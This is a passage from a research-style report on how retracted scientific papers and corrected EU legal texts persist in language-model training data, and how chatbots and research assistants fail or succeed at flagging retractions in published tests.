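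The first check of these matches failed because only 25 of 30 were correct. Gracia kept the matching rule and measured its accuracy on 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct. Adjusting the number of matches for this accuracy gives about 12,200 retracted papers, or roughly one in three of those he searched for. In health and biology, the share was nearly half.

For 115 of the 145 correct matches (79%, uncertainty interval 72% to 85%), peS2o contained no mention of the retraction. If the same share held across the whole estimate, around 9,700 papers would have no sign of their retraction in the collection, although all of these retractions were already public when the collection ended.

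The filters used to build peS2o probably explain why so many retraction notices are missing. A full paper had to have an abstract, at least five paragraphs and at least 500 words, and an abstract on its own had to have at least 50 words. Many retraction notices are a single paragraph with no abstract, so they would be excluded. This explanation is an inference, because Soldaini and Lo do not discuss retractions. Their records have fields for a document's date, source and identifier, but none for its standing. They also removed reference lists, including any citations of retraction notices.

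Not all of the 12,200 papers contain false findings. Among the raw matches, 27% of the retractions involved errors or findings that the journal considered unreliable. Another common reason, at 22%, was rigged peer review or a paper mill, which is a business that sells fraudulent papers. Plagiarism came to 11% and duplicate publication to 10%. (One notice can give several reasons.)

The 79% figure also covers only one collection. A model trained on peS2o is usually also trained on web pages, news and Wikipedia, which may mention a retraction.

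Anthropic's Claude made all the readings and judgments behind Gracia's figures, and the checks on its readings were further readings by Claude. No person checked the cases, apart from a law student who reviewed a few legal examples and answers. If Claude consistently overlooked some kind of retraction mention, the repeat readings could have overlooked it too, though Claude can surely judge whether two titles refer to the same paper. Gracia also has a commercial interest, since Loxyn develops the measuring instrument used in the study and has filed patent applications. In the study's favour, he wrote down each step and his predictions in advance, published the data, and reported six failed checks and several wrong predictions.

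One of the failed checks showed that peS2o has almost no reference lists, so Gracia could not count the papers in it that cite retracted work and instead checked a random sample of retracted papers in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Of the 397 that the index contained, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper had 637 of the total 2,210. In the PubMed figures, a few papers also account for a large share of the later citations.

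### Memory and labels in a test on EU law

Gracia's model tests used corrections to EU law, not retractions. As with retractions, the original text stays in circulation after an official notice corrects it. For example, the French version of one directive set a minimum period of one year for keeping certain records, and a later notice, called a corrigendum, changed this to two. A public dataset of legal training text lacked 95.5% of the corrections he could test and still had the erroneous wording.

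He prepared 59 questions from the more serious corrections, each with an answer that differs between the original and the corrected text. He put the questions to five models without giving the models any documents. The models were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and three from Mistral with 7, 24 and 128 billion parameters.

| Answer | Number (of 295) |
|---|---|
| Matched the erroneous original | 57 |
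| Matched the corrected text | 70 |
| Matched neither | 167 |
| Said it did not know | 1 |

When an answer matched only one version, it was the erroneous one 45% of the time. With only 59 questions, the interval is wide, from 31% to 60%. Larger models did no better. The rate was 53% for corrections to the scope of a provision, which Gracia considers the most debatable kind, and 32% for the others. Perhaps most worrying, only one of 295 answers was an admission of ignorance, although more than half matched neither version. However, the short prompt pushed the models to answer.

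Guessing between the two versions would also produce an error rate near one half. Gracia therefore showed the same models both passages side by side, in both orders, and asked which one was correct and currently applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second, and chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs.

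He then labelled one passage as the original text and the other as the corrigendum, each with its date. With these labels, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, and did so in both orders for 235 of the 236 pairs. Mistral 7B chose it only 65% of the time. For questions where a model had earlier given the erroneous answer from memory, the labels raised the share of correct choices from 48% to 91%.

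So the larger models could use information about which version was current when it was given to them, but they could not recall it from memory. Their training text may have contained both versions without the models learning which was current, or it may have contained neither, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

The labels also made the test very easy. A person who knew no EU law could get a perfect score by picking the passage marked "corrigendum". The result shows that the models can read a label and act on it when asked to choose.

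Retractions differ from this in two ways that could matter. There is usually no corrected version to prefer, so a model has to recognise that the only text it has is unreliable. And if the user asked only for a summary, the model would have to mention the retraction without being asked. The closest evidence on retractions themselves comes from Thelwall's benchmark, where models nearly always recognised the three labelled articles, but he had asked them directly about retraction.

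Other documents may also outweigh a label. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from different sources in a synthetic test. The models preferred more credible sources, but repeating a claim could reverse that preference, and instructions in the prompt did not fully correct this. If an assistant retrieves one labelled paper and five articles that cite it as sound, the assistant might treat the paper as sound despite the label.

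Gracia did not show that the models' errors came from the datasets he examined. He predicted that a legal model trained on a collection that includes the uncorrected legal dataset would prefer the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often than the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred that wording in 53.0% of pairs, against 54.6% for the general model, a difference that chance could easily explain. He also had no control questions about passages that were never corrected, so some of the errors may only reflect how hard EU law is to remember.

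### Changing the training text

Gracia proposes that each document in a training collection should have a field pointing to any correction or retraction notice, so that developers can drop, replace or flag the document. The records already exist, since Crossref publishes retractions in a form that software can read. (Assistants can also look these up when a user asks a question, which is a separate approach with its own problems.)

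Dropping retracted papers is the simplest option and would remove only 12,200 documents, about 0.03% of peS2o. But the citing articles would remain, and nearly all of them treat the findings as sound. In the omega-3 case, even removing every article that cited the trial would have left the 23 that relied on it indirectly. A model that wasn't trained on a paper will also be less able to recognise it and warn a user about it. Dropping is probably best for plagiarised and duplicate copies, because the original stays in the collection.

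Flagging keeps the paper and puts a label such as "RETRACTED" in its text. Experiments with other kinds of labels have had mixed results. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that putting each document's web address before its text made training more efficient and let users steer the model by adding an address to their prompts. But *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label and found that only web addresses sped up training. Scores for a document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. Neither paper tested whether a label makes a model less likely to treat a document's claims as true.

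Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, come closer to that question. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and statements with the other tag never did. They then trained the model on new statements that had the same tags but no related questions and answers. The model learned more from the new statements with the reliable tag than from those with the other tag.

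The effect was small, although it grew with model size, and the model also learned some of the false statements. The effect also depended on how consistently a tag appeared with true or false statements. This could be a serious problem for retraction labels, because most of the surrounding literature is consistent with the retracted paper. A model that learned the label's meaning only from the other documents might treat labelled papers as quite reliable. But "retracted" is an ordinary word whose meaning models have already learned, which gives it an advantage over a random tag.

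Linking would go further by putting the retraction notice next to the paper in the training text. The model could then learn that the paper was retracted and, if the notice gives a reason, why. The paper and notice would appear together whenever the model trained on that document, but not when it trained on articles citing the paper. Developers could add the notice to those articles too, but that would take more work.

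Repairing a model after training looks harder. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to make two models forget claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, the larger collection that includes peS2o. They wrote several questions about each claim, trained each model to forget the answers to half the questions, and tested it on the other half. With one standard method, the OLMo model mostly lost particular wordings but kept the claims. Its rate of exact answers fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used in that training, but only from 85% to 78% on the rest.

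Another method did make the Llama model fail on both sets of questions, but it also lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from 65% to 51%. Teaching a model new findings is also unreliable. With the best methods in *ScienceMeter* (2025), models learned 71.7% of the new scientific knowledge and retained 85.9% of the old.

None of these experiments trained a model on labelled retractions. A direct test would train two models on the same papers, one with retraction labels and one without, and compare their rates of misses, false alarms and unprompted warnings. Even if the labels worked, they would cover only the retractions known when the developers prepared the text. Journals retracted the 91 papers in Paul and colleagues' test after 2024, and peS2o ends in January 2023, so it could not have included labels for those retractions.

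## Chatbots asked about retractions: one author's reference list and fifteen retracted papers

Most popular chatbots can now search the web, so they should be better at finding retractions than models that answer from memory. In 2025 and 2026, three groups of researchers published tests of chatbots on retracted papers. The chatbots generally did better, but they still missed a large share of the retractions. In one test, they also wrongly said that many papers had been retracted.

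### Joachim Boldt's reference list

Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthesiologist, has the most retractions of any researcher on Retraction Watch's leaderboard. Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and colleagues used his publications to build a test, published in the *Journal of Clinical Anesthesia* in October 2025. Their list of 132 references contained 50 retracted papers by Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 unretracted papers by other people named J. Boldt.

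They gave the whole list to 21 chatbots. They wrote the prompt as a user who was preparing a paper from a database a few years old, feared that some references had since been retracted, and wanted to know which ones. Thelwall told Retraction Watch that a conscientious author might do this to avoid the tedious work of checking each reference.

*Informações erradas, acusações falsas, linguagem ambígua* (Reis, Fago and colleagues, 2025), a conference summary from the same team, gives the averages and the range across chatbots. The counts in the table were calculated from its percentages.

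| Papers on the list | Average share called retracted | Average count | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 retracted papers by Boldt | 42.7% | 21.4 | 0% and 94% |
| 50 intact papers by Boldt | 17.8% | 8.9 | 0% and 54% |
| 32 intact papers by other J. Boldts | 4.5% | 1.4 | 0% and 21.9% |

The average chatbot flagged about 32 papers as retracted, 21 correctly and 10 incorrectly. It missed another 29 retracted papers. An author who deleted every flagged reference would lose 10 usable papers and still cite more retracted papers than they had removed.

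Individual chatbots varied widely around the averages. One found 47 of the 50 retracted papers, and at least one found none. Some may have searched the web while others answered from memory, but neither account of the test reports which did. Even a chatbot that can search may not run 132 searches to answer one question.

The list was also unusual because 38% of the papers on it had been retracted. Suppose an author submits 1,000 ordinary references, two of them retracted, and the chatbot performs as it did on papers by the other J. Boldts. It would find about one of the two retracted papers and raise about 45 false alarms, so roughly one warning in 50 would be right. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because those 32 papers were by people who shared a surname and an initial with a notorious author. In Thelwall's test of models without web access, false alarms on ordinary articles were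 about eighty times rarer.

### The author's reputation or the paper's record?

The chatbots labeled Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted about four times as often as papers by other people named J. Boldt, probably because they based their answers on the author. News stories about a fraud mostly name the researcher, so a model may have learned that Boldt has many retractions without learning which papers were retracted.

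Reputation can't be the whole explanation, though. A chatbot that relied only on Boldt's name would flag the intact papers as often as the retracted ones, but on average the chatbots flagged the retracted ones 2.4 times as often. They also flagged some intact papers, which a chatbot with accurate information about every paper would never do.

A rough calculation shows how much information and guessing might each contribute. Suppose a chatbot has information about some of the retractions and guesses about the rest of Boldt's papers, calling 17.8% of them retracted. To reach 42.7% on the retracted papers, it would need information about roughly 30% of them. About 15 of its 21 correct accusations would then come from information and six from guesses. By this estimate, the chatbots had information about twice as large a share of the retractions as Thelwall's offline models recognised, although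 Boldt's case is exceptionally famous. The calculation treats 21 very different chatbots as one, so it's only an illustration.

Reis and colleagues also found that the chatbots that caught more of the retracted papers wrongly flagged more of Boldt's intact ones (a correlation of 0.83). This suggests that the chatbots differed a lot in how readily they called a paper retracted. If they had differed mainly in how much information they had about individual papers, the better ones would have caught more retractions without flagging more intact papers. The correlation would also arise if some chatbots had learned more about the whole scandal, which would help them identify particular retractions but also make them more likely to flag Boldt's other papers.

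The chatbots could have been reacting to a paper's topic rather than its author. Boldt's intact papers are presumably on much the same topics as the retracted ones, and the other J. Boldts may work in entirely different fields. Giving the chatbots the same list without the authors' names, or adding intact papers on the same topics by other anaesthesiologists, could settle this.

Some suspicion of Boldt's remaining papers is reasonable. A journal may not have investigated a paper yet, and a careful colleague would want to know about the author's record before relying on it. The chatbot should report that record rather than falsely state that a journal retracted the paper. Even suspicion is unfair to an unrelated researcher named J. Boldt.

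### "Worth double-checking"

The team ran the first round in April 2025. In July they retested seven of the 21 chatbots, using the original prompt and a shorter one. According to Retraction Watch, the answers changed, and some now fell between "retracted" and "not retracted", describing papers as "worth double-checking" or as "high-risk papers to verify". Reis and colleagues attribute these phrases to Llama 4 and Perplexity, and add that many of the chatbots advised the user to check the results in PubMed and the Retraction Watch database.

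Neither account gives the number of answers that changed, and why they changed is unclear. Companies often update their chatbots, and the shorter prompt may have mattered too. A chatbot can also give two different answers to the same prompt on the same day.

Metze told Retraction Watch that the hedged answers are useless in practice, which seems too harsh as a general rule. A chatbot that has incomplete information about a retraction should give a hedged answer, and the hedge would be useful if papers that received one were retracted more often than the others. No published figures show whether they were. But in the first round the average chatbot gave no warning for 29 of the 50 retracted papers, so an author who hopes to save time by skipping some references still has to check the whole list.

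### Fifteen papers and five questions

For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, published in May 2026, Sebastian Labenbacher and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz took the steps a researcher usually takes when starting on a new topic. They tested the free versions of six general chatbots and three research assistants (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) between June and September 2025.

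They chose the ten most cited retracted papers on Retraction Watch's list and five that journals had retracted close to 23 May 2025. The famous ones include Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine, an early trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and an influential study of memory loss in mice. For each paper they asked the tool five questions in a single conversation:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
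2. Give relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the paper, identified by title and authors.
4. Is the paper retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

The order of the questions is sensible, because the word "retracted" appears only after the tool has had three chances to mention a retraction unprompted. The researchers also removed any retraction label from the titles. The fifth question reveals the answer to the fourth, but the tool has already answered the fourth by then.

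Two researchers marked every answer right or wrong. A tool had to state plainly that the paper was retracted, and answers that called it "controversial" or "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. This rule is defensible for someone deciding what to cite, since many heavily criticized papers have not been retracted. But under it, an answer that warns the reader gets the same mark as one that presents the paper as sound, so the scores understate how often a user would have received some kind of warning.

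The main score was the number of papers for which a tool got all five questions right. The table gives this score and the number of papers that the tool used without a warning in its answers to the first two questions. No paper can count toward both numbers, so subtracting them from fifteen gives the number of papers for which the tool got the overviews right but failed on the summary, the direct question or the reason.

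| Tool | All five correct (of 15) | Used without warning in an overview | Failed only on a later question | Marks that changed on repeat (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
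| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 9 | 19 |

Getting all five right is a demanding standard. A tool that answered each question correctly 88% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would meet it for only about 53% of papers, which is ChatGPT 5's score. The Graz researchers' conclusion that free tools "are currently not able to detect, exclude, or appropriately flag" retracted literature is therefore too strong. Several of the tools could do this for about half of these papers, though not reliably.

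Fifteen papers are also too few to rank the chatbots. Allowing for chance, ChatGPT 5's true rate could be from about 30% to 75%, and Copilot's from about 11% to 52%. The gap between the general chatbots and the research assistants is much more convincing, because the general chatbots produced 36 fully correct sets out of 90 and the research assistants produced none out of 45. The researchers suspect that the research assistants rely on databases that miss recent retractions.

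OpenEvidence, an assistant for health professionals, was tested separately because it covers only medical literature. It did well in the overviews but was poor at identifying the retracted papers.

### Overviews and direct questions

Copilot and Claude made most of their errors at different stages. Copilot used only two of the retracted papers without a warning in its overviews, the fewest of any tool, but failed on nine of the other 13 when asked about them by name. Claude used six without a warning in its overviews and failed on only two of the other nine. A user may therefore get a good answer from Claude about a named paper but still pick up a retracted one from its overviews.

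A low failure count in the overviews doesn't necessarily mean that a tool was careful. The researchers marked an overview as correct if it flagged the retracted paper or never mentioned it. A tool could omit a paper because of the retraction, because its search missed it, or because it preferred newer work on the topic. To see how often the tools find a given paper at all, the researchers later ran the first two questions with unretracted papers. The tools found the paper in up to 90% of cases, but they were newer versions than those in the main test. Copilot may have failed only twice because it filtered well or because its search was shallow.

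The article reports that most systems gave wrong or incomplete information in response to the direct question, but its main results don't include a separate score for each tool on that question. The closest substitute is the count of later failures, which combines three questions. That count is a minimum, because a tool that used a paper without warning in an overview may have failed on the same paper again later.

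A more serious gap is that the researchers never asked the direct question about an intact paper. A chatbot that called every paper retracted would have passed the fourth question 15 times out of 15. Metze's team found false alarms when they mixed intact papers into the list, so high scores on retracted papers alone offer little reassurance.

For at least one of the fifteen papers, "yes, it was retracted" is a correct but incomplete answer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet because of problems with how the trial's researchers had assigned participants to diets, and published a corrected version in 2018. An overview that discussed the trial might have referred to the corrected version, and the article doesn't explain how the researchers testing the chatbots would have marked that.

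### The same question twice

The researchers asked every question twice. In 90 of the 675 pairs of answers, one answer was marked right and the other wrong. The share of such pairs ranged from 3% for ChatGPT 4 to 25% for Consensus.

The more consistent tools weren't necessarily more accurate. SciSpace changed its mark only seven times in 75 but never got a paper fully right. ChatGPT 4 was the most consistent and got six papers fully right, while the less consistent ChatGPT 5 got eight.

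Asking a chatbot twice whether a paper has been retracted therefore helps only if the answers differ, because the user then knows to look the paper up. If it answers "not retracted" both times, it may be repeating the same mistake.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested the chatbots ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question that only that paper should answer, such as which study concludes that certain particles from bone marrow stem cells may help treat glioblastoma, a brain cancer. They noted whether each answer used a retracted paper and whether it mentioned the retraction.

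| Chatbot | Answers using a retracted paper (of 93) | Mentioned the retraction | Share of those answers with a warning | Answers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 62% | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 46% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 82 |

The article's text and table disagree on two of these counts. One sentence gives the number of Grok 3 answers that used a retracted paper as 53, but the table and a later sentence give 69. The lower number must be wrong, because Grok 3 and ChatGPT used the same paper in 59 cases. There is also a trivial difference in the number of ChatGPT warnings, which is 47 in the text and 46 in the table.

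The chatbots were asked which study reached a certain conclusion, and the retracted paper was the correct answer. They failed only when they named it without warning that it had been retracted, which ChatGPT did 28 times and Grok 3 did 37 times. Yao and colleagues, however, treat the use of a retracted paper as a misuse, as their title shows.

Seen that way, these results are the most encouraging so far. Without being asked, ChatGPT mentioned retractions in most of the answers where it used a retracted paper, and each time it gave a reason and advised caution. In Thelwall's grading test, GPT-4o mini mentioned no retractions in 6,510 reports.

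Web search probably explains much of the difference. The article does not state whether the chatbots were searching, but when the researchers asked about intact papers, ChatGPT gave links for half of them. A model working only from memory would also struggle to identify 74 specialised papers from their conclusions. Nearly all of DeepSeek's answers had made-up references, so they look much more like those of a model without search.

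Yao and colleagues collected the papers by searching PubMed for titles that contained "retracted" or "retraction" along with "stem cell". Every retraction in the test was therefore marked in a PubMed title, and a chatbot that looked there had a good chance of seeing it. Papers with less conspicuous notices would probably have produced fewer warnings.

Grok 3's warnings may also have depended on the earlier questions. Its answers, including those on retractions, became more detailed as a session went on, and this pattern restarted after each pause. Yao and colleagues describe this as a short-term learning curve. A more ordinary explanation is that a chatbot tends to continue in the style of its earlier answers, so one mention of a retraction makes another more likely. Someone who opens a new chat and asks about a single paper would not get that benefit.

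The researchers also asked about 20 unretracted papers from the same journals and years as 20 of the retracted ones. None of the chatbots called any of them retracted. DeepSeek's result is uninformative because it did not identify any of the 20 papers. The other two chatbots' results are encouraging, but a chatbot with a 10% false-alarm rate could easily raise no false alarms in a sample of only 20. A notorious author and a hint of retraction may also have encouraged the false alarms about Boldt's papers, and these questions included neither.

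The same group ran a smaller test, published in the *Journal of Advanced Research*, asking ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to an MIT Technology Review article that beSpacific reposted, the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The Graz researchers, however, say the same test showed that more than 70% of prompts produced answers that used retracted studies without acknowledging it. Five of 21 is 24%, so the two descriptions can't both be right if they measure the same thing.

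### Scores that reward a chatbot for finding nothing

*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, cites the stem-cell test as evidence that chatbots used 84 of the 93 retracted papers. The total is right if one counts each paper used by either ChatGPT or Grok 3 (74 plus 69, minus the 59 they shared), but it leaves out the warnings. The score that *Dead Science Walking* proposes for such systems does take warnings into account:

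score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all papers cited as support)

If an answer cites nothing, the formula divides by one instead of zero, so the answer gets a perfect score of 1. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction does not lower the score, which is better than counting every use.

If the formula is applied to the stem-cell answers, with each of the 93 answers counted as one supporting citation, ChatGPT scores 0.70, Grok 3 scores 0.60 and DeepSeek scores 0.99. The formula rewards DeepSeek for inventing most of its references, because a paper that doesn't exist can't have been retracted. The Graz overview marks have a milder version of this fault, since a tool that fails to find the retracted paper gets full marks.

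A fairer test would first check that the chatbot had found the right paper, then check whether it gave a warning. By that standard, ChatGPT's result is 62%, and DeepSeek has almost no result.

Invented references have since become less of a problem. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a July 2026 study in cardiology, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, nine of them on one broad new topic. But a chatbot that stops inventing papers will cite more real ones, and some of those will have been retracted. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper in 93 answers, largely because it could hardly find any papers.

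### Chatbots in 2026

All of these tests used chatbots from 2025 or earlier, and there does not seem to be a comparable test of models released in 2026. Newer models may well do better. Gubailovsky's November 2026 article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses change over time. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. The Boldt results are now roughly that old, but that doesn't show that poor reporting of retractions is among the weaknesses that disappeared.

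Two examples show that chatbots had not completely stopped omitting retractions by October 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. Its first choice was a study by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher with a long list of retractions. ChatGPT said the study had passed peer review but did not mention that it was retracted in April 2017.

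They also asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a molecule on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT offered a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The journal had retracted it in July 2024 because of falsified data.

These are anecdotes, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them. McIntosh and Agrawal do not report how many questions they tried, which version of ChatGPT they used or whether it searched the web. They also study problems in the scientific record for a living, so they would know where to look for a failure. Still, both mistakes are bad, because the user had asked specifically for trustworthy research and the soy retraction was more than nine years old.

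Human authors have been making the same mistake. According to McIntosh and Agrawal, 19 of the soy study's 94 citations and 60 of the TIGIT paper's 529 came after the retractions. A chatbot that judges papers by citation count would rate the TIGIT paper highly.

Slower, more thorough searches may catch more of these cases. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* reports a test of one retracted paper in which the "deep research" modes of OpenAI's and Google's chatbots both mentioned the retraction, which they had found in a Retraction Watch post. Most retracted papers never get their own news article, so a general web search would find less about them.

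### A disease that does not exist

Searching the web can also introduce new errors. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes the supposed symptoms as sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. Her team described the disease in blog posts and two sham preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

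Anyone who read as far as the funding sources would have known that something was wrong with the preprints. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* reports that the team made up the authors and their affiliations, and listed funding from the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" and the "Galactic Triad".

Even so, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a real condition by April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. The disease was probably too new to be in the model's training text, so Copilot presumably found it in search results. Osmanovic Thunström, who called preprints "academia's sort of tabloids", was surprised at how much weight the chatbots gave them. But the blog posts were online too, and Copilot may have relied more on them.

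A retraction check would not have helped because the preprints had no notice against them at the time, and the preprint server took them down only later. To avoid the mistake, a chatbot had to flag the absurd details or the lack of other literature on the disease. For a retracted paper, it only has to find an existing notice.

The hoax also fooled people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as genuine sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper after the hoax came to light. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, so a current model could easily have been trained on text that identifies it as a hoax, and repeating the experiment would require another invented disease.

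## Research assistants that search paper databases, and the retraction records they depend on

Research assistants such as Elicit and Consensus search a large collection of papers, give the most relevant passages to a language model and return an answer with references. In the nine-tool test from Graz, the three research assistants did not get a single paper fully right, and journalists found a similar weakness that summer. These tools should handle retractions better than general chatbots, because they keep a record of every paper they search and could store its standing there.

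*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test by MIT Technology Review. In June 2025, the magazine asked four tools questions based on the 21 retracted medical imaging papers that Weikuan Gu's team had used to test ChatGPT. It later published what the companies told it.

| Tool | Retracted papers used (of 21) | Retractions mentioned | The company's account, September 2025 |
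|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 5 | 0 | Removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted, and is still gathering other sources |
| Perplexity | 11 | 0 | Does not claim to be 100% accurate |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | 0 | Does not automatically detect or remove retracted papers |
| Consensus | 18 | 0 | Now combines several sources of retraction data |

The four tools used a retracted paper in 51 of 84 possible cases and never mentioned a retraction. The differences between the tools are harder to interpret because the magazine reports no results for papers that weren't retracted. Elicit's low count, like Copilot's in the Graz test, could reflect a shallow search rather than careful filtering.

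Consensus made the clearest improvement. Its cofounder Christian Salem said that until recently the company "didn't have great retraction data". It then added data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus used five of the 21 papers, down from 18. That drop is too large to be chance, and the new data probably caused it, but a retest on the same papers can't show how well the fix works on others. In the Graz test, which ran from June to September, Consensus still used six of 15 retracted papers without a warning.

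Users may find it hard to learn how these products currently handle retractions. In November 2026, none of the dozens of articles listed in Elicit's *Help Center* mentioned retractions in its title or summary, though the articles on Elicit's sources and limitations may cover them.

### From the journal's notice to the databases

The library of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center tried out three assistants on one recent retraction. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* concerns a 2021 article in *Breast Cancer Research* on the drug tamoxifen and brain metastasis, which the journal retracted on 12 May 2025. For an assistant's user to learn of this retraction, six things have to happen:

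1. The publisher issues a notice and labels the article.
2. Crossref or Retraction Watch records the retraction.
3. An index such as PubMed or OpenAlex marks the article.
4. The assistant updates its own copy.
5. The assistant's software includes the mark in what it gives the model.
6. The model mentions the retraction in its answer.

If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would reach the user only about 74% of the time.

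The publisher handled the tamoxifen retraction well. The article's page has a red banner with a link to the notice, and PubMed also shows a large warning. Many other retraction notices are late or hard to recognise.

The NISO recommendations, approved in June 2024, are meant to make publishers' practices uniform. Besides the labels on the title and PDF, NISO wants publishers to link the article and the retraction notice to each other, make the notice free to read, and send machine-readable alerts to the databases that received the article. The colon in "RETRACTED:" distinguishes the label from other uses of the word in titles, such as those of dental papers about retracted teeth.

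NISO's voluntary practice lists 23 pieces of information to record about a retracted article and 20 about its retraction notice. The reason for the retraction is recommended but not essential, and NISO did not propose a standard list of reasons.

Retraction Watch updates its database every working day and includes many retractions that publishers never reported to Crossref. Its cofounder Ivan Oransky avoids calling the database comprehensive. He told MIT Technology Review that accuracy requires manual work, and that a complete record would take more resources than anyone has.

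Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026) compares Crossref's and Retraction Watch's records as of August 2026. Together they list 80,705 papers as retracted, of which 58,449 (72%) appear in both, 20,458 only in Crossref's records and 1,798 only in Retraction Watch's. If all the entries are right, an assistant that used only Retraction Watch would miss about a quarter of the retractions, and one that used only Crossref would miss about 2%.

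The two records are less independent than this comparison suggests, because Crossref's interface now includes entries from Retraction Watch. Those entries probably explain much of the growth in Crossref's count, from about 14,000 retractions in 2023 to nearly 79,000. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore come from counting the same entries twice.

Publishers register a DOI, a permanent identifier, for each article, and a retraction notice should have its own. But in about 26% of Crossref's retraction entries, the notice has the same DOI as the article, so software can't look up the notice separately.

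Separate DOIs don't help if an index confuses a retraction notice with the paper it retracts. Tesseract Academy found that OpenAlex marks about 95% of retraction notices as retracted papers. An assistant that removes everything OpenAlex marks as retracted, as Elicit describes doing, would remove those notices too. It would then have no document explaining why a journal retracted a paper.

OpenAlex rarely fails to mark a retracted paper. Of 20,779 retracted papers that Tesseract Academy looked up there, only 22 had no mark. But in March 2024, Portenoy (2024) announced in *Retractions data update* that OpenAlex had marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only corrections or expressions of concern. OpenAlex has since fixed this. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* traces the error to the use of a single yes-or-no field, and warns that the error also affected services that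 take their data from OpenAlex.

### The copy inside the assistant

PubMed and the publisher's page correctly marked the tamoxifen article as retracted, but not all of the three assistants that MSK Library tried did. SciSpace found the article but gave no warning, and its PDF had no watermark. When the librarians asked its chat function whether the article had been retracted, it replied that the paper did not discuss this. They think SciSpace had stored the original file and never replaced it. NISO asks databases to watermark stored copies of retracted articles or replace them when the publisher supplies a new version.

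Consensus gave no warning either, but it linked to the publisher's page, where a user who clicked would see the banner. Elicit had a newer PDF with a watermark on every page, and the word "RETRACTED" appeared throughout the PDF's plain-text version, but Elicit's summary still did not mention the retraction. SciSpace therefore seems to have failed at the fourth step, and Elicit at some later point.

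The five retracted papers Elicit cited in the MIT Technology Review test are a little surprising, since OpenAlex misses so few retractions. Elicit may have added its filter after June. It may also have failed to match records across its sources, which include Semantic Scholar and PubMed as well as OpenAlex. If the software doesn't connect a paper from Semantic Scholar to the right OpenAlex record, the retraction mark won't transfer.

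Retractions are especially easy to miss when looking up a preprint. A preprint usually has a different DOI from the published article, so the lookup may not find the article's retraction. NISO suggests that publishers consider notifying preprint servers of retractions, but each server decides what to do with the information.

An assistant's retraction data can also be out of date. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines don't check retraction data in real time. More frequent checks are possible, since EBSCO, which supplies databases to libraries, updates its retraction data daily and matches it to search results by DOI. Developers also need a current source. Crossref warns that software still connected to an older experimental interface receives out-of-date Retraction Watch data. A check built on that interface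 could miss every recent retraction without producing an error.

### What the model receives and what it leaves out

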